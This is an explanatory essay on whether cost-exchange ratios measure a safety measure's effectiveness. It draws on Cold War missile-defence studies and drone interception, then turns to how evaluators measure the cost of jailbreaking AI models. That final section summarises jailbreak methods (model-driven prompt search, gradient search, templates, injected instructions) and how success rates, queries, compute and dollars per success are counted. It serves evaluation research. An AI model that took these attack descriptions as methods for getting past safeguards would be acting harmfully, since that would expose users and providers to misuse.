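# Can cost-exchange ratios measure how effective a safety measure is?

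## What is a cost-exchange ratio, and what would make it valid?

A cost-exchange ratio compares what a protective measure costs an attacker with what it costs the defender. Military planners used it during the Cold War to judge defences against nuclear missiles. Computer security analysts and AI evaluators now collect figures for both costs, and some AI evaluators report the dollar cost of breaking a model's safeguards. The ratio is appealing because both sides have limited budgets, and a single number comparing their spending seems to show whether the defence is effective. Whether the ratio is valid depends on which costs it includes and what the reader concludes from it.

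### The definition and its direction

In missile defence, the ratio usually takes this form:

cost-exchange ratio = attacker's added cost of getting one more warhead through ÷ defender's added cost of offsetting it

"Offsetting" means restoring the level of protection that existed before the attacker enlarged its force. Suppose the attacker must spend $6 million to get one more warhead through, and the defender must spend $9 million to cancel that gain. The ratio is 6/9, or about 0.67, which means the attacker spends about 67 cents for every dollar the defender spends. This exchange favours the attacker. A ratio above 1 would favour the defender.

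The same division works for other safety measures. The numerator is the imposed cost, meaning the extra money, time, computing or effort an attacker needs because the measure exists. The denominator is the defender cost, meaning the total burden on the people who run the measure and the people who have to live with it.

Some analysts invert the ratio. Field and Spergel, in *Cost of space-based laser ballistic missile defense*, divide the defence's cost of destroying a missile by the offence's cost of deploying another one. The example above then gives 1.5, and a ratio below 1 favours the defender. A reader who sees only the number 1.5 and assumes the wrong convention will conclude that the wrong side has the advantage.

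The word "added" in the definition matters just as much. A marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, while an average cost is the total divided by the number of units, and the two can give very different ratios for the same defence. Suppose an attacker has bought 100 missiles at $3 million each, and a defender has bought one radar for $400 million and 100 interceptors at $2 million each. For simplicity, assume every interceptor hits. Dividing the totals gives 300/600, or 0.5, which appears unfavourable to the defender. If the attacker then buys a 101st missile and the defender buys one more interceptor, the marginal ratio is 3/2, or 1.5, which appears favourable because the defender has already paid for the radar. But if the radar can track only 100 objects, the defender must also buy a second radar to counter the 101st missile, and the marginal ratio falls to 3/402, less than 0.01.

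Real estimates diverge in the same way. *Damage Limiting* (1964), a Pentagon study of nuclear defence by the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, estimated how much the United States would have to spend, relative to Soviet spending on the attack, to keep a given share of its manufacturing capacity intact. With 70% of capacity surviving, the incremental ratio was 0.9 to 1 and the total ratio 3.3 to 1. (These ratios put the defender's spending first; inverted, they are about 1.1 and 0.3.) They differed because defending against Soviet missiles that American forces could not destroy before launch, such as those on submarines, required a large initial outlay. After that, each further Soviet dollar cost the United States roughly one dollar to offset. With only 40% of capacity surviving, both ratios were 0.5 to 1. Someone could therefore cite the 70% figures to claim either that defence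 cost about as much as offence or that it cost more than three times as much.

### Price, imposed cost, efficiency and effect

Reports on safety measures often confuse four quantities, and the example of a door lock shows how they differ. A householder replaces an old lock with a better one for $90. A burglar could open the old lock with a $15 pick, but the new one requires a $60 tool and nine more minutes.

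The direct price is what one side pays for the item itself: $90 for the lock, $60 for the tool. The burglar would have spent $15 anyway, so the imposed cost is $45 plus nine minutes in view of the street. Those minutes may worry a burglar more than the money does, but they are easy to leave out of the calculation because they have no price. The $45 also applies only to the first burglary. The burglar can reuse the tool on the next house with the same lock, which takes nine minutes but no more money.

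A cost-exchange ratio measures efficiency, which is output per unit of resource spent. The output it counts is burden on the attacker. If we count only money, the lock's ratio is 45/90, or 50 cents of burden on the burglar for each dollar the householder spends.

The effect is the change in harm. Say the house has a 2% chance of a break-in each year and a break-in costs $5,000, so the expected loss is $100 a year. If the lock halves the chance, its effect is worth $50 a year. If the burglar uses the kitchen window instead, the chance is still 2% and the effect is zero. If the burglar knows about a $20,000 necklace in the bedroom, he will probably buy the tool, spend the nine minutes and take the necklace. Effectiveness, meaning how far a measure achieves its purpose, depends on which case is true, but a locksmith testing the front door would report the same ratio of 0.5 in all three.

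Defence budgeting has the same problem with much larger sums. The US Navy has shot down Houthi drones over the Red Sea with SM-2 and SM-6 missiles, which cost roughly $2.2 million and $4.3 million each. Schuh (2026), in *From Platform Costs to Campaign Effects*, points out that these prices leave out the destroyer, its crew, its fuel and its supply network, although the full cost of a ship shouldn't be charged to one shot. Price can also mislead in the other direction. The F-117 stealth aircraft had a higher unit price than conventional aircraft but was a cheaper way to hit targets in the 1991 Gulf War. By Schuh's account, 20 F-117s were enough to strike 28 targets, while a package of 41 conventional aircraft, many of them escorts and jammers, struck eight at most.

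Even cost per target hit can measure the wrong output. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, recalls an example from the defence economists Charles Hitch and Roland McKean, in which the Allies in the Second World War look for the way to sink the most enemy ships with the least labour. The Allies needed to stop those ships from achieving their objectives, and laying mines might do that with less labour, without sinking many of them. A planner who ranked weapons by cost per ship sunk could therefore choose the wrong weapon even if the calculations were correct.

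### Validity belongs to the reading

In measurement theory, validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a number as a measure of what it is said to measure. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), which draws on a 1995 paper by the psychologist Samuel Messick, applies validity to an interpretation and use of test results, not to a test or model itself. Evidence for one use does not validate another. *Position* (2025), a paper against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, gives the example of a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which would find no pulse but would not lead anyone to conclude that the robot is dead.

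We can't judge whether a cost-exchange ratio is valid until someone states what they want to conclude from it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out a procedure for machine-learning benchmarks, based on the work of the measurement theorist Michael Kane. The evaluator states the intended inference, lists the conditions under which it would hold, and then gathers evidence on those conditions. For the lock, the claim "opening this door costs a burglar $45 more" requires a fair test with the tools that burglars actually use. The claim "this lock halves the risk of a break-in" requires the same test, plus evidence that even a better test of the lock would not provide: that there is no easier way in, that the extra trouble puts burglars off, and that the contents of the house are not worth the trouble.

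Evidence of validity can take several forms, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out for tests of AI systems. A score has content validity if it covers the whole of what it is meant to measure, not only the part that is easy to measure. A burglar's cost that omits the nine minutes lacks content validity. A score has criterion validity if it correlates with an outside yardstick, which for a lock could be burglary records from houses with and without it. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not move with things unrelated to what it should measure. As a measure of harm, the ratio is weak in this respect, because if the shop sells the $90 lock at half price, the ratio doubles from 0.5 to 1 but the number of burglaries doesn't change.

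A reader can also create a new interpretation without noticing. For example, multiplying a measured attack cost by a guess at how many attackers exist produces an estimate of risk. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* implies that this estimate needs its own evidence, which the original test does not supply.

### Three readings of a ratio

The weakest conclusion people draw from cost-exchange ratios is a ranking of similar measures by efficiency. That ranking is valid only if the measures face the same attacker, protect the same thing, and have their costs counted by the same rules. A second Pentagon study, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), includes a careful example of a closely related comparison. The analysts compared six means of limiting damage, from fallout shelters to anti-submarine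 warfare, by the cost of cancelling another thousand pounds of Soviet missile payload. They then allocated the money so that the last dollar spent on each means brought the same return.

A correct ranking by cost-exchange ratio doesn't show whether the top-ranked measure is good enough. A $100 lock that adds $300 to a burglar's costs has a ratio of 3, and a $2,000 steel door that adds $3,000 has a ratio of 1.5, so the lock is twice as efficient. But if the burglar expects to clear $1,000 from the house, he will pay the extra $300 and not the extra $3,000, so only the door will keep him out.

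On a stronger reading, the ratio indicates which side can sustain the contest. The argument is that if each step costs the attacker less than it costs the defender to answer, the attacker can keep adding until the defender gives up. Kent (2008) describes a damage-limiting analysis he led for the Pentagon in the 1960s in *Thinking About America's Defense*. Its main conclusion was that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any American investment in limiting damage with a larger attack that cost less than the investment.

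This reading requires marginal costs, but they have to hold over the whole race, not just the next step. They also depend on choices the opponent has yet to make. In the January 1964 study, the incremental ratio at 70% survival rose from 0.9 to 3 American dollars per Soviet dollar if the Soviet Union placed one missile at each site instead of three.

The ratio also leaves out each side's budget. Suppose an attacker pays $1 million for each added warhead and a defender pays $2 million to offset it, a ratio of 0.5. If the attacker has $100 million and the defender has $1 billion, the attacker runs out of money after 100 warheads, while the defender still has $800 million. In the September 1964 study, analysts priced Soviet weapons as if American manufacturers had built them, and they noted that the resulting ratios did not represent the relative strain on the two economies. Willingness to spend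 also matters. Costlow objects that the argument assumes an adversary who knows the true ratio, wants to spend the money and has no more pressing use for it.

The strongest interpretation is that the ratio shows how much harm a measure prevents. The same September study gives this some support. For a given country, type of attack and mix of attacking forces, the analysts found that the same ratio of defensive to offensive spending corresponded to roughly the same percentage of survivors across a wide range of threat sizes. But the percentage differed between the two countries, even at the same ratio of 1 to 1. If the United States spent as much on limiting damage as the Soviet Union spent on creating it, about 70–75% of Americans would survive a Soviet second strike. If the Soviet Union matched American spending in the same way, about 55% of its people would survive. The analysts attributed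 the difference to how each population was distributed, to forces the United States had already paid for, and to American anti-submarine forces with no Soviet counterpart in the calculation. All of these percentages are model estimates that have not been tested in a war.

The model connected spending with outcomes, which the ratio could not do by itself. Economists and security scholars make this connection with a contest success function, a formula that relates the expected outcome of an attack to what the attacker and the defender have each invested. *How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale* (2019) bases its account of the offence-defence balance on such functions, and treats that balance as the relative efficacy of the two sides' investments. Anyone who infers prevented harm directly from a cost-exchange ratio is assuming some function of this kind, so the evidence for the inference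 can be no stronger than the evidence for the function.

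## What have missile-defence disputes shown about the ratio?

Missile defence has the longest record of using cost-exchange ratios to decide what to build, and decoys were part of the argument from the start. In 1961 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, cancelled an early interceptor called Nike-Zeus. According to the defence consultant Francis Hoeber in the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985), McNamara said he did so because the Soviet Union could easily design decoys to fool the radar, and the defence would then have to shoot at all of them. Hoeber doubts that it was so easy. He writes that the US Air Force spent billions of dollars in the 1960s without designing a decoy that fooled American test radars, and that researchers all but concluded that the best decoy was an armed warhead.

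### Several warheads on one missile

An extra warhead is cheap if it shares a missile with others. The September 1964 study for the Director of Defense Research and Engineering assumed that a Soviet missile aimed at an undefended city would carry one 10-megaton warhead. Against a defended city, the same missile would carry five 200-kiloton warheads and 22 decoys that the radar could not distinguish from warheads.

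By the study's formula, such a missile would cost about $17.4 million, and the same office's January 1964 study priced an interceptor at $1.25 million. A rough calculation can assume that the defender already owns the radars, fires one interceptor at each object and never misses. With a single warhead to stop, the missile then costs about 14 times as much as the interceptor. With five warheads and a radar that can pick out the decoys, it costs 2.8 times as much as the interceptors needed. With 27 objects to shoot at, it costs about half as much as the interceptors. The prices are the same in all three cases, so the ratio depends on how many warheads the missile carries and whether the decoys work.

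The prospect of interception also weakened the attacker's missiles in a way their price does not reflect. Five 200-kiloton warheads add up to one megaton, so the attacker gives up nine-tenths of the missile's explosive yield. The loss in destructive power is smaller, because several small explosions spread their energy better than one large one. The analysts called such losses, which a defence could cause without firing, "virtual attrition" and allowed for them in their calculations.

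### The ratio fell as the goal rose

The January 1964 study for the Director of Defense Research and Engineering modelled fallout shelters together with Nike-X, the successor to Nike-Zeus. For each level of American spending, the analysts estimated how many reliable Soviet missiles it would take to leave only half the American population alive. They priced each of those missiles at $25 million. Dividing the cost of the extra missiles by the cost of the extra defence gives a ratio for each step:

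| Programme | Total US cost | Soviet missiles needed | Ratio for this step (attacker ÷ defender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No civil defence | $0 | 100 | – |
| Fallout shelters for the whole population | $5.8 billion | 450 | 1.5 |
| Shelters, plus 15 defended target areas | $15.1 billion | 620 | 0.46 |
| Shelters, plus 30 defended target areas | $23.2 billion | 770 | 0.46 |
| Shelters, plus 60 defended target areas | $35.9 billion | 830 | 0.12 |

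The shelters added more to the attacker's costs than the defender spent on them, but defending the last 30 areas added only 12 cents for every dollar the defender spent. The analysts had designed the interceptor deployment for an attack of 400 missiles, so the table understates what a defence built for larger attacks could do. But the analysts found diminishing returns for every means of defence they examined.

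Missile defence has diminishing returns because the defender protects the most valuable cities first and a well-informed attacker avoids them. The analysts described missile defence as forcing the attacker to use extra missiles on each defended target. The attacker does so only once the remaining undefended targets are worth less per missile than the defended ones. To save more people, the defender must therefore protect smaller cities too, and in the model each defended area needed its own $400 million radar installation.

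The ratio fell as the share of the population to be protected rose. With only shelters and active defences, keeping 62% of Americans alive would have cost the United States $80 million for each $25 million missile the Soviet Union added, a ratio of 0.31. Keeping 82% alive would have cost $500 million per missile, a ratio of 0.05. Including American strikes on Soviet missile sites improved the ratio for the United States. The next table gives the results for $15 billion of Soviet spending, inverted to put the attacker's cost first. Its bottom row corresponds to the earlier example, in which 70% of manufacturing capacity survives.

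| Population surviving | Marginal ratio, three missiles per site | Total ratio, three per site | Marginal ratio, one missile per site | Total ratio, one per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 62% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 69% | 1.1 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

If the Soviet Union put three missiles at each site, the marginal ratio stayed the same between 62% and 75% survival, while the total ratio fell by almost three-quarters. If it put one missile at each site, both ratios fell at every step.

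### From the ratio to the ABM Treaty

Kent, who led the September 1964 study, says it directly influenced policy. Its published charts showed the United States spending 80 cents for every Soviet dollar to keep 70% of its population alive, and $1.70 to keep 90% alive. Kent recalls that his team later decided these figures were too low because they relied on the official rouble-dollar exchange rate. Pricing Soviet missiles at American costs raised the figures to about $2 for 70% and probably $6 for 90%, and McNamara saw the revised figures.

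The 1964 document does not quite fit this account. It already uses American costs for Soviet weapons, the correction Kent says was missing. He also describes the figures as the cost of answering a Soviet increase, which would make them marginal. Yet his totals for 70% survival, $28 billion of American spending and $37 billion of Soviet spending, give a ratio of 0.76, so the published 0.8 appears to compare totals. Kent was writing more than 40 years later and had lost many of the original graphs. Whichever record is right, a change in how analysts priced Soviet weapons was enough to shift the advantage at 70% survival from the defender to the attacker.

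McNamara concluded that this was a race the United States would probably not win and should avoid. His other objection did not depend on the ratio. Even if the programme worked and 70% of Americans survived, critics would point out that more than 60 million would be dead. He proposed negotiating a treaty with the Soviet Union to restrict nationwide defences and prepare the way for limits on offensive weapons. The two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972.

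Kent's memoir is good evidence that the ratio shaped McNamara's thinking in 1964, but weaker evidence that it led to the treaty, which came eight years later, after McNamara had left office. A treaty also changes the conditions under which the ratio applies, because the calculation assumes that each side is free to respond to the other.

### Nitze's criterion and the Strategic Defense Initiative

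The argument resumed in the 1980s with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's research programme on defences against ballistic missiles, some of them in space. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms reduction negotiations, set three conditions for deploying any defences the programme produced. They had to be effective, able to survive an attack on themselves, and "cost effective at the margin".

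A defence's ability to survive attack matters because the cheapest way to counter it may be to attack it. Kent gives an example from the 1960s, when American planners believed that the Soviet Union might have 40 interceptor sites around Tallinn with 15 interceptors each. If each interceptor had an 80% chance of success, 520 of 1,000 American warheads would get through. If the planners aimed 160 of the 1,000 at the sites, 696 of the other 840 would get through, which is 176 more without buying any additional warheads.

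Costlow quotes two versions of Nitze's third condition. In 1985 Nitze said defences must be cheap enough to add that "the other side has no incentive to add additional offensive capability". In 1986 he said a defence must be able to stay effective for less than the offence would have to spend to overcome it. The 1986 version requires a marginal ratio above 1. The 1985 version is a prediction about the opponent's behaviour, which also depends on how much the opponent is willing to spend. Hoeber's example of spending that ignored the exchange ratio is the Soviet Union, which probably spent $100 billion on air defences that President Carter believed American bombers could penetrate with relative impunity.

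As an arms negotiator, Nitze also saw a use for the criterion. According to Costlow, he wrote in his memoirs that American technology could not meet it at the time, but that an unexpected breakthrough might have given the United States leverage in talks.

According to Hoeber, SDI's critics argued that maintaining and improving the defence would always cost the United States much more than countering it would cost Moscow. One Soviet source put the cost of effective countermeasures at 1–2% of the system's. Hoeber replied that this may have been true in the 1960s, but that costs were now moving in the defender's favour, because missiles were a mature technology while computing, sensors and communications were getting cheaper every year. The cost of a basic electronic logic gate had fallen from about $10 in the late 1950s to $0.00002. Hitting a missile in its boost phase, the first three to five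 minutes of flight, would also destroy all its warheads and decoys at once, so putting many warheads on one missile would become a weakness. The Soviet Union could shorten that phase to a minute or two with faster-burning rockets, but it would need more of them because each would carry less.

Hoeber's estimates of the ratio are less persuasive than his account of the technology. He reasoned that if a defence stopped 90% of warheads, Moscow would need eight to ten per target to be highly confident of destroying it, which suggested it would spend 15 to 20 times as much as the defender. If the defence stopped 50%, Moscow would need about three warheads and would spend at least six times as much. In both cases the cost ratio is about double the number of warheads, which implies that a single warhead costs about twice as much as the whole defence of the target. Hoeber gives no calculation to support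 this, and the defences he was pricing were still being designed.

The number of warheads an attacker needs is also very sensitive to the interception rate. If the defence stops each warhead independently with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* warheads gets through is 1 − *q*ⁿ. Three warheads against a 50% defence give the attacker an 87.5% chance. The attacker needs 20 warheads for the same chance against a 90% defence, so Hoeber understated his own case. But he also warned that a nominal 90% might turn out to be anything from 60% to 95%. At 60% the attacker needs about four warheads, and at 95% about 41. Nobody could know in 1985 where in that range an unbuilt system would fall, so the ratio could be wrong by a factor of ten even if everyone agreed on prices.

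Later estimates did not support the hope that defences in space would be cheap. The National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) put the 20-year cost of 650 space-based interceptors at $187–311 billion. Even the least ambitious version would cost about ten times as much as any other system the report examined, and it was rated poor against missiles launched in salvos. The report did not estimate what the attacker would spend, so its figures cover only the defender's half of Hoeber's ratio.

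### Ukraine's interceptor drones

In March 2026 Military Times reported that a Patriot interceptor costs over $3 million. The Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, costs as little as $35,000 to make. When Ukraine uses a Patriot against a Shahed, the ratio is 35,000/3,000,000, or about 0.012, so Ukraine spends roughly $85 for every dollar Russia spends.

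Ukraine has responded with small drones that ram other drones or explode beside them. These cost $3,000 to $5,000 each, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has claimed a success rate above 60%. The expected cost of a kill is the price divided by the success rate, so at 60% a kill costs $5,000 to $8,300. On those figures the ratio is between 4 and 7, so Russia now spends more than Ukraine on each exchange.

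The February figures in the same report are less favourable. Interceptor drones flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed just over 1,500 Russian drones, or about 24% per sortie. If every sortie uses up an interceptor, a kill costs $12,600–21,000 and the ratio is between 1.7 and 2.8. The cost per kill may be lower, because some interceptors may return and fly again. But the 1,500 included drones of various types, and about a third of the drones in Russia's mass attacks are foam-and-plywood decoys, which cost Russia less to lose than Shaheds. The prices also leave out the radar that guides the pilots, which the commander of one leading unit said they needed most.

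Interceptor drones look far better than Patriots for this job, even on the worst of these assumptions. They accounted for more than 70% of the Shaheds shot down over Kyiv in February. But to know how well the city was protected, we would also need to know how many Shaheds got through and what they hit.

### What the prices leave out

Newspapers often contrast a $2 million American naval missile with the $2,000 Houthi drone it shot down over the Red Sea. In *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Wes Rumbaugh argues that this comparison leaves out what the missile was protecting. The US Navy was defending its own ships and commercial ships on a route that carried about 10% of the world's seaborne trade in 2023. Peter Mitchell, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, also argues that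 the right comparison is between the cost of the interceptor and the loss it prevents.

We can write their argument as a rule. Firing is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the amount by which firing reduces the chance of a hit, *L* is the loss a hit would cause, and *c* is the cost of the interceptor. The price of the incoming drone doesn't appear anywhere. If a hit would destroy a $2 billion destroyer, a $2 million missile is worth firing even if it reduces the chance of that by only 0.1 percentage points. Most drones would do much less damage than that, but the drone's price would still be irrelevant to the decision.

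A cheaper weapon can also cost more overall once the damage from missed attacks is included. Suppose a $10,000 weapon stops 80% of attacks and a $2 million weapon stops 95%. If a hit causes $50 million of damage, the expected total cost per attack is about $10 million with the cheaper weapon and $4.5 million with the more expensive one. If a hit causes $1 million of damage, the totals are about $0.2 million and $2 million. The expected totals are equal when a hit causes about $13 million of damage, and above that the more expensive weapon costs less overall.

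CSIS describes a case of this trade-off. The destroyer USS Gravely shot down an anti-ship cruise missile with its Phalanx gun, whose rounds were probably cheaper than the missile. A calculation based on prices would favour the gun, but using it meant letting the missile come within a mile of a roughly $2 billion ship and its crew. Longer-range interceptors cost more partly because they can stop a threat further away and protect other ships in the area.

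Israel seems to have applied something like the value rule in October 2024, when Iran launched 200 ballistic missiles at it in one night. Mitchell says Israel deliberately let some of the less dangerous missiles through to save interceptors. He calculates that if 10% of the missiles had reached Israeli cities, 20 warheads of 750 kilograms each would have exploded there.

The critics' remaining objection is that the ratio leaves out part of the attacker's reasoning. Costlow points out that Nitze's criterion also assumes the adversary does not already believe it can defeat the defence. Senior Russian officials have often said that they can defeat American missile defences, and if they believe it, they have no need to build more missiles in response, whatever the ratio. An attacker may also face risks that are not financial. Costlow imagines a system that can stop 200 missiles. An adversary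 that launched more than 200 to overwhelm it would risk appearing to begin an all-out first strike, and the United States might respond as if it were one.

Mitchell adds that the ratio leaves out attacks that the defence deters. That's true, but deterrence is hard to prove. When no attack comes, the defence may have deterred it, or the enemy may never have planned one. The ratio can therefore undercount a defence's benefits by an unknown amount.

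Costlow's comparison with other weapons is weaker. He points out that the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford cost about $13 billion and that a far cheaper weapon could presumably sink it, yet nobody rejects carriers for that reason alone. But a carrier has uses besides surviving attack, whereas an interceptor's main purpose is to stop missiles. If an enemy can cheaply offset each added interceptor, the defender loses most of what it paid for. Costlow would keep the cost-exchange criterion but not reject a defence on that basis alone.

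### Stocks run out

People who use the value rule to defend expensive interceptors still have to account for their limited supply. CSIS concedes that the United States cannot answer every Houthi attack indefinitely, but argues that the interceptors give it time to find another way to end the threat. The Modern War Institute article also accepts that using a Patriot missile against a $500 drone is unsustainable.

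The 2026 war between the United States and Iran showed how quickly a defender can deplete its stock of interceptor missiles. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Quick Look at the Cheap Ways to Shoot Down Strike Drones* cites a CSIS report that found American forces used more than half of their pre-war inventory from 28 February to 8 April. Rebuilding the stock could take up to four years. If it takes that long, the United States was using interceptors more than 30 times as fast as it could replace them.

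That comparison contains no prices. Even with an unlimited budget, the United States could still have been short of interceptors in April 2026, because factories could not produce them in time. Price and scarcity are separate problems, though they often go together because complicated missiles are both expensive and slow to build. Ukraine's interceptor drones help with both. The country produced 100,000 in 2025, and front-line units were receiving more than 1,500 a day that winter.

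Scarcity also changes the value rule. Suppose a $3 million interceptor would certainly stop a drone that would otherwise do $10 million of damage. Firing it saves $7 million. Now suppose it is the last interceptor, and there is an even chance that a ballistic missile will arrive before the next delivery. The missile would do $200 million of damage if nothing stopped it. If the interceptor would stop that missile too, it is worth $100 million in reserve, and the commander should let the drone through. Economists call this the interceptor's shadow price, the value of a scarce item in its best alternative use. The cost *c* in the rule should be the shadow price whenever it is higher than the purchase price. The rule then accounts for both the critics' point about value and the reply about stocks.

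### Which of the three readings survives

The ratio doesn't measure the harm a defence prevents, so the strongest reading of it is wrong. In an example Kent worked out in 1991, the harm changes greatly while the number of warheads destroyed stays the same. A defender has 200 interceptors, each with a 70% chance of success, and faces 1,000 warheads aimed at 1,000 targets. It destroys 140 warheads. The most valuable quarter of the targets contains half the total value. If the defender can't tell where each warhead is going, it saves 14% of the value. If a radar placed further forward shows where the warheads are going, the defender can protect the 200 most valuable targets, and the same 140 interceptions save about 32%. Apart from the cost of the radar, the exchange of interceptors for warheads is the same in both cases.

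The claim that the ratio shows which side can sustain the contest holds only in a weaker form. McNamara based his decision on it, and the 1964 analysts supported it properly by modelling how the Soviet Union would respond to each American programme, which a comparison of two prices does not do. For a war already under way, stocks and production rates are better evidence of who will run out first.

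The ratio holds up best under its weakest reading, as a way to rank similar measures by efficiency. Interceptor drones are a more efficient choice than Patriots against Shaheds by any reasonable count, but the measures being compared must be able to do the same job. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the Gepard, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, can destroy a Shahed for $300 to $1,000. That is cheaper still, but the gun's range is so short that a city needs many of them. No number of interceptor drones can replace a Patriot against a ballistic missile. The National Research Council committee dealt with this by listing costs alongside separate ratings for usefulness, resistance to countermeasures and technical maturity. It judged that an airborne laser had little operational utility, even if it was less expensive, because its range was too short.

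## How is the cost imposed on an attacker measured?

Evaluators carry out attacks on an AI model's safeguards themselves and add up the resources they use. They have no price list for these attacks, whereas Pentagon analysts could price Soviet missiles at American manufacturing costs. Evaluators mostly study jailbreaks, which get a model to comply with requests that its safeguards should stop. They have measured the queries, computing and money a jailbreak takes, and the choice of unit can change which attack appears to take the least.

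### What a success rate leaves out

Most evaluations report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its goal. The evaluator often allows several tries at each harmful request and counts a success if any of them works. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked for a defamatory article. One complies at once, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth try. If the evaluator allows ten tries, both models score 100%, although the attacker needed ten times as much effort to succeed with the second.

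A low attack success rate can also mislead. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker from the AI safety company Gray Swan. One of its tests hides malicious instructions in material that an AI system is processing. These attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same small, independent chance of working, an attacker who tried 1,500 times would succeed about 90% of the time. But if 2.3% of the test cases were vulnerable and the rest were immune, the attacker would still succeed only 2.3% of the time. The reported rate fits both possibilities, so evaluators have to record how success grows with the number of attempts to tell them apart.

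### Counting queries

The simplest measure of effort is the number of queries the attacker sends to the target model. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave 11 published attacks the same query budget, which they call B. For each of *n* harmful requests, sᵢ(B) is 1 if any of the first B replies fulfils the request, and 0 otherwise. The success rate at that budget is

ASR@B = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ(B)

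Calculating an attack's success rate at every budget from 1 to 100 queries gives a curve instead of a single number. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model, the curves of two attacks cross. After five queries, a method that uses a second AI model to search for prompts had succeeded on 60.5% of requests, and a method that keeps trying random variations had succeeded on 43.5%. After 100 queries, the random method led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Results from only one of these budgets would not have shown that the ranking reverses.

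He and colleagues also report the average number of queries per request. They stop counting at the first success and count a failed request as B queries, the full budget, which makes difficult targets look easier than they are. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, the random method averaged 64.2 queries and succeeded on 54.5% of requests. Dividing the average by the success rate gives about 118 queries per success, which is more than the budget for any single request. The search method averaged 27.5 queries and succeeded on 85% of requests, or about 32 queries per success. One attack never succeeded against one of the models, so its average was exactly 100. With a budget of 1,000, the average would presumably have been close to 1,000.

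Queries are a practical unit of measurement. An attacker who can reach a model only through its provider has to send queries, and outsiders can count them. The count also reflects a risk that has no price, because providers limit how fast customers can send queries and may suspend an account that keeps sending hostile ones.

But the count leaves out work that attackers do on their own machines. The most successful method in the comparison had an average success rate of 98.7% across five models and needed only 3.9 queries to the target per request. It kept that number low by first making many calls to the attacker's own model. Other methods made fewer of those calls but queried the target more. No method that used an attacker model needed the fewest of both at every success rate, so He and colleagues report the two separately. An attacker who fears suspension would rank the methods differently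 from one who is short of computing power.

### Counting computing operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues put all of this work on one scale by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. They estimate the operations a model needs to process a piece of text as

operations ≈ 2 × N × L

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and L is the length of the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An 8-billion-parameter model producing a 250-token reply needs about 4 trillion operations. The total for an attack includes the target model, any model that writes the attacker's prompts, and a judge model that decides whether each reply is harmful. Some attacks also calculate how small changes to the prompt would affect the target's output. This gradient search requires access to the model's internals and many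 more operations per step.

The researchers ran three kinds of attack on ten models, with at most ten queries per request. For each budget, they plotted the share of requests that had succeeded against the average number of operations. Their main measure is the compute needed to reach 50% risk, which is the average number of operations at the smallest budget where at least half the requests succeed.

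This figure showed differences that success rates did not. Moving from a version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion raised the compute needed for gradient search from 20 trillion operations to 400 trillion. For a simple attack using ready-made templates, the compute rose only from 8.2 trillion operations to 22.8 trillion, and the success rate after ten queries fell only from 99% to 94%. A developer who tested only gradient search would conclude that the larger model took 20 times as much compute to break, although an attacker using templates would need less than three times as much.

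The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparisons. The judge has 8 billion parameters and processes about 1,800–2,200 tokens each time, so by the formula a single judgement takes at least 29 trillion operations. Several of the published totals, including the 8.2 trillion above, are lower than that. The judge's contribution to the published totals must therefore differ from what the printed formula gives.

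Counting operations also misses work that someone else has already done. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as a zero-FLOP attack, however much computing went into finding them. He and colleagues object that outsiders can't calculate the operations of a commercial model exactly, because its provider doesn't publish the necessary details. The count would therefore be a guess for the models that most people worry about.

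### Money per success

Money is easier to compare with an attacker's budget. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure called expected cost per success:

expected cost per success = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs

An attacker's cost per success is the average cost of a try divided by the success rate, as with Ukraine's interceptor drones. Irregular, which builds tests of AI models' hacking abilities, gives two examples from one state-of-the-art model. In a cryptography challenge, the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, so a success cost $224. In a challenge that involved moving through a network, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 a run, so a success cost $965. Even with success rates this low, many criminals could afford those sums.

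The calculation has to include the failed runs. The successful runs cost only $2.87 and $7.15 on average, because the model stopped once it reached the goal, while failed runs often continued to the limit. Averaging only the successes would understate the cost of the network challenge by a factor of 135.

The cost also depends on when the attacker gives up on a run. Suppose every successful run in the network challenge had finished before it cost $10. An attacker who stopped each run at $10 would then pay at most $240 per success instead of $965, with the same model and the same task. Irregular's figure depends on the evaluator's stopping rule, which allowed up to 1,000 steps per run.

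When successes are rare, the estimate can be very uncertain. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If the figure came from a single success, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000.

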